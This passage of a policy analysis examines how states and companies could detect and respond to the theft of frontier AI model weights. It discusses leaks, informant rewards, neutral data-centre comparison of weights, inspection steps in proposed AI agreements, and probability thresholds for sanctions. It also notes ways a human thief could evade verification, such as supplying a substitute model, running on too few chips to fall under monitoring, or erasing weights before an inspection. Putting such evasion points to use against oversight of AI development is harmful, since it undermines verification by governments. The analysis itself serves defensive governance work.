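Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, that large groups find it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each person who knew about a theft had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year (an invented figure), there would be a 94% chance that someone in a group of 287 would reveal it that year. For a group of five, the chance would be 5%. A thief who runs a finished model needs far fewer people than a developer who trains one, so silence from insiders is weak evidence of innocence.

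Rewards and protection could make people more willing to talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying a programme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests asylum for informants and their families. Interviews might reveal inconsistencies even when nobody intends to confess, but lie detectors are not reliable enough to settle a case.

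Intercepted messages or payment records could identify the thief directly, as they did with Klaus Fuchs and Peter Williams. National intelligence agencies are much better placed to collect them than an international body. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from governments. But a government may keep its evidence secret, as with the telegrams about Fuchs, and other countries then have to decide whether to trust that government.

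Agencies will also learn less about what a computer is doing than about who is communicating or making payments. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing without cooperation.

**Inspection of the suspect's weights.** Neither company would want to show its weights to the other for a direct comparison. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre for checks of this kind, which could work here as follows:

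1. Both sides inspect the building and its hardware, and agree on the program that will make the comparison.
2. Each side loads its weights in encrypted form.
3. The program compares them inside hardware that hides the data from both sides.
4. Each side learns only whether the weights match.

If a program could not settle the question, human examiners could look at the data and report a single yes or no. In extreme cases, they might have to live in isolation for years to keep them from passing on what they had seen. Harack and colleagues doubt this would be workable in most cases.

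The suspect could supply a different model. If it sells a product, inspectors could check that the supplied weights give the same answers as the product. If the suspect uses the model only in private, they would have nothing to compare the weights with. Harack and colleagues make the general point that an inspector can examine the system a state presents, but it is much harder to prove that no second, secret system exists.

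### What proposed AI agreements say about suspicions

No international agreement gives inspectors the right to look for stolen weights. The closest analogues are proposals to limit AI development, which face a similar problem of detecting secret activity from incomplete evidence.

These proposals give downstream indicators a modest role. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that an unexplained gain in capability can only show a need for further investigation, partly because nobody can predict a model's capability well from the chips, data and methods used to make it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that secret models used internally are harder to monitor than released ones. Baker and colleagues warn that the effects of a violation may appear late and be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

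The most detailed procedure is in a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition, with these steps for a suspected violation:

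| Step | What it requires | Time or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A concern raised by any member | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, an answer in 5 days |
| Inspection of a suspected site | "Credible information" and consensus of the governing council | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 inspections a year in one country |
| Sanctions or loss of chips | The council's finding that a violation occurred | None stated |
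| Sabotage or military action | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | Last resort, except in emergencies |

The draft's articles on inspections and military action don't define "credible" as a probability. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and an inspection needs consensus, so either country could apparently block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which the inspected state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

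Stolen weights would also be easier to hide than the activities the draft is meant to stop. The draft requires monitoring only for groups of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Two servers with eight H200s each, enough to run a leading model, have about that much, so they could narrowly escape monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect searches to become quite difficult below 100 chips. Inspectors could watch the vehicles leaving a suspected site during the 24 hours before the inspectors got in, but a thief could erase the weights in that time without moving anything.

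Baker and colleagues propose a more gradual response to ambiguous findings. A verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious facility or staff more closely, and then ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could demand that the suspect switch off its chips during the investigation. It could also apply part of a penalty, or apply the penalty with some probability, so that a state could not get away with many small, ambiguous violations. Such penalties make sense as deterrence, but when the suspected violation is weight theft, they would sometimes punish a distiller or an honest developer who had not stolen any weights.

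### How much proof each response needs

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and leave it to governments to decide how much certainty they need. The answer should depend on what they intend to do. If C is the cost of acting against an innocent suspect and L is the loss from failing to act against a guilty one, acting is worthwhile when the probability of theft, p, satisfies:

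p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each response would prevent a loss of 50 if the suspect were guilty:

| Response | Cost if the suspect is innocent | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | 1 | 2% |
| Inspection | 10 | 17% |
| Sanctions | 200 | 80% |

A capability jump and a wrong name together gave a probability of at most 5%, which would justify questions but not an inspection. Adding a 20-to-1 trace of a break-in brought the probability to 67% in the three-way comparison. That would easily justify an inspection but not sanctions, because about a third of the suspects punished on such evidence would be innocent.

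In practice, the harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate. A false accusation can provoke retaliation, damage an honest company and make the accuser less credible the next time. It may also reveal a canary or an intelligence source. A missed theft lets the thief keep using the model and perhaps steal the next one by the same route. But sanctions can't retrieve the copy, so they may prevent less harm than the theft has caused, which would raise the probability of theft needed to justify them.

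The owner can search its own records, replace passwords and move its next model to more secure machines without accusing anyone. These steps would be worthwhile even if no theft had occurred, so a 2% probability of theft could be enough to start them.
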